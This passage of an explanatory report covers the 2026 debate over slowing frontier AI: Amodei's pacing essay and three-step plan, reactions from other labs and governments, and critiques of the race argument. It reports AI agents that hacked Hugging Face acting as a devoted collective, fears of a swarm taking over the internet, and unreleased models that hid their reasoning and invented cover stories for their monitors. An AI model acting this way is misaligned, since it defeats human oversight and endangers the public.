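Evan Hubinger replied the next day, putting the danger at more than 10%. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe and was "not clearly on track" to have one. He considered the risk from present models low. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, sees the exchange as evidence of a trap in which everyone believes in the danger, but anyone who stops alone hands the lead to whoever is least worried.

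On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). He said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and because the agents that hacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the internet. Like Bengio after ChatGPT, he changed course when the danger seemed close and he had seen an example of it, rather than when he first thought it likely.

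He proposed three steps:

- Each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with government help where competition law stood in the way.
- Democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The other two steps, the ones that would slow development, depended on other people. Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but that pacing did not mean halting the training of new models.

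The day before the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that Altman had told his staff OpenAI was open to slowing down but doubted that competitors would coordinate (Devor, *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet 'swarm' threat*). Altman then endorsed the essay and promised to admit evaluators too. Musk also supported it, but said research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold back what they developed (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*).

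Governments were less receptive. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to preserve an American monopoly. The Chinese complaint had some basis, since Amodei wanted to slow down without giving up the American lead, which gave China little reason to agree.

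### A duty to build or a licence to build

Critics think AI executives use fear as an excuse to do what they already wanted to do. Coxon warned that people were using excessive fear of OpenAI and China to justify moving faster. Karpf points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei called for restraint when his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, with talk of a $30 trillion market. Karpf argues that technology companies pursue profit unless regulation changes their incentives, so an executive's sincerity matters less than who has the power to overrule him.

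Amodei defends building AI by arguing that refusing would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments. He also argues that the chance of disaster depends on how carefully people build AI, and so is not fixed. If several companies will build it anyway, replacing a careless one with a careful one could make everyone safer.

Founders who distrusted the existing AI companies added new competitors without replacing the old ones. Google kept developing AI after Altman founded OpenAI, and OpenAI kept going after Amodei left to start Anthropic. Musk then founded xAI. Even if each new company was more careful than the last, there were now more companies in the race, and in the standard models of a race, extra competitors tend to make everyone less careful.

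The argument for building also has no natural stopping point, because a company can nearly always find a rival it considers less responsible. The one condition Amodei gives for stopping is that Anthropic comes to believe nobody could build AI safely. Hubinger's admission that the company has no plan for superintelligence did not meet that condition, because someone might still find one. Even Rotblat, whose condition for leaving the Manhattan Project was much clearer, was slow to act on it.

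The builders' best evidence is that OpenAI agreed to admit outside evaluators days after Anthropic promised to do so. Amodei reported in November that Anthropic had begun working with evaluators. A race to the top should work this way, though admitting evaluators is a small concession compared with slowing down. Companies' responses to compulsory rules are a harder test, because a company can abandon a voluntary safeguard when it becomes expensive. Axios reported that Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. OpenAI said it was working on safeguards that governments had yet to require.

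Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the years since he left OpenAI had been almost a "side-by-side experiment" in two ways of running an AI company. But the companies copy each other's methods, hire from the same pool of researchers and race against each other. Anthropic may have made OpenAI more careful, but it may also have made OpenAI move faster. Nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done without Anthropic.

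It is also uncertain what the founders would have done without their fear. Amodei, a biologist, joined the field in 2014 because he thought AI would help cure diseases, and he says he understood the risks only later. Without those worries, he might have kept building AI at OpenAI, so fear probably influenced where and how he built it more than whether he did. Altman's email is better evidence that fear led to a company that would not otherwise have existed, but he too may have had ambitions that he left out.

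### Models too dangerous to release

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that by November, many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest models could be released safely. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They told her that the models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or invented a cover story for the people monitoring them. An unreleased version of Claude had just proved the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been unable to prove for more than 150 years.

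Her sources disagreed about the remedy. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. The sources also feared that executives would put profits before safety. They were anonymous, so readers can't tell how many of their colleagues agree with them. Most people who share these fears have evidently stayed in their jobs, perhaps to make the models safer from inside, to keep their pay, or both.

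One proposal was to keep the strongest models for use inside the companies and sell only products made with their help. This would protect the public from some kinds of misuse, but it might not slow the race. Amodei was alarmed in September mainly because AI had begun to help build its successors, and a model can do that work without being on sale. Musk's suggestion that companies hold back new abilities while research continues has the same weakness.

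OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. It said it had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. That delay is more relevant than a late release because it postponed the model's creation, not just its sale. Anthropic did not tell Axios that it had stopped training new models.
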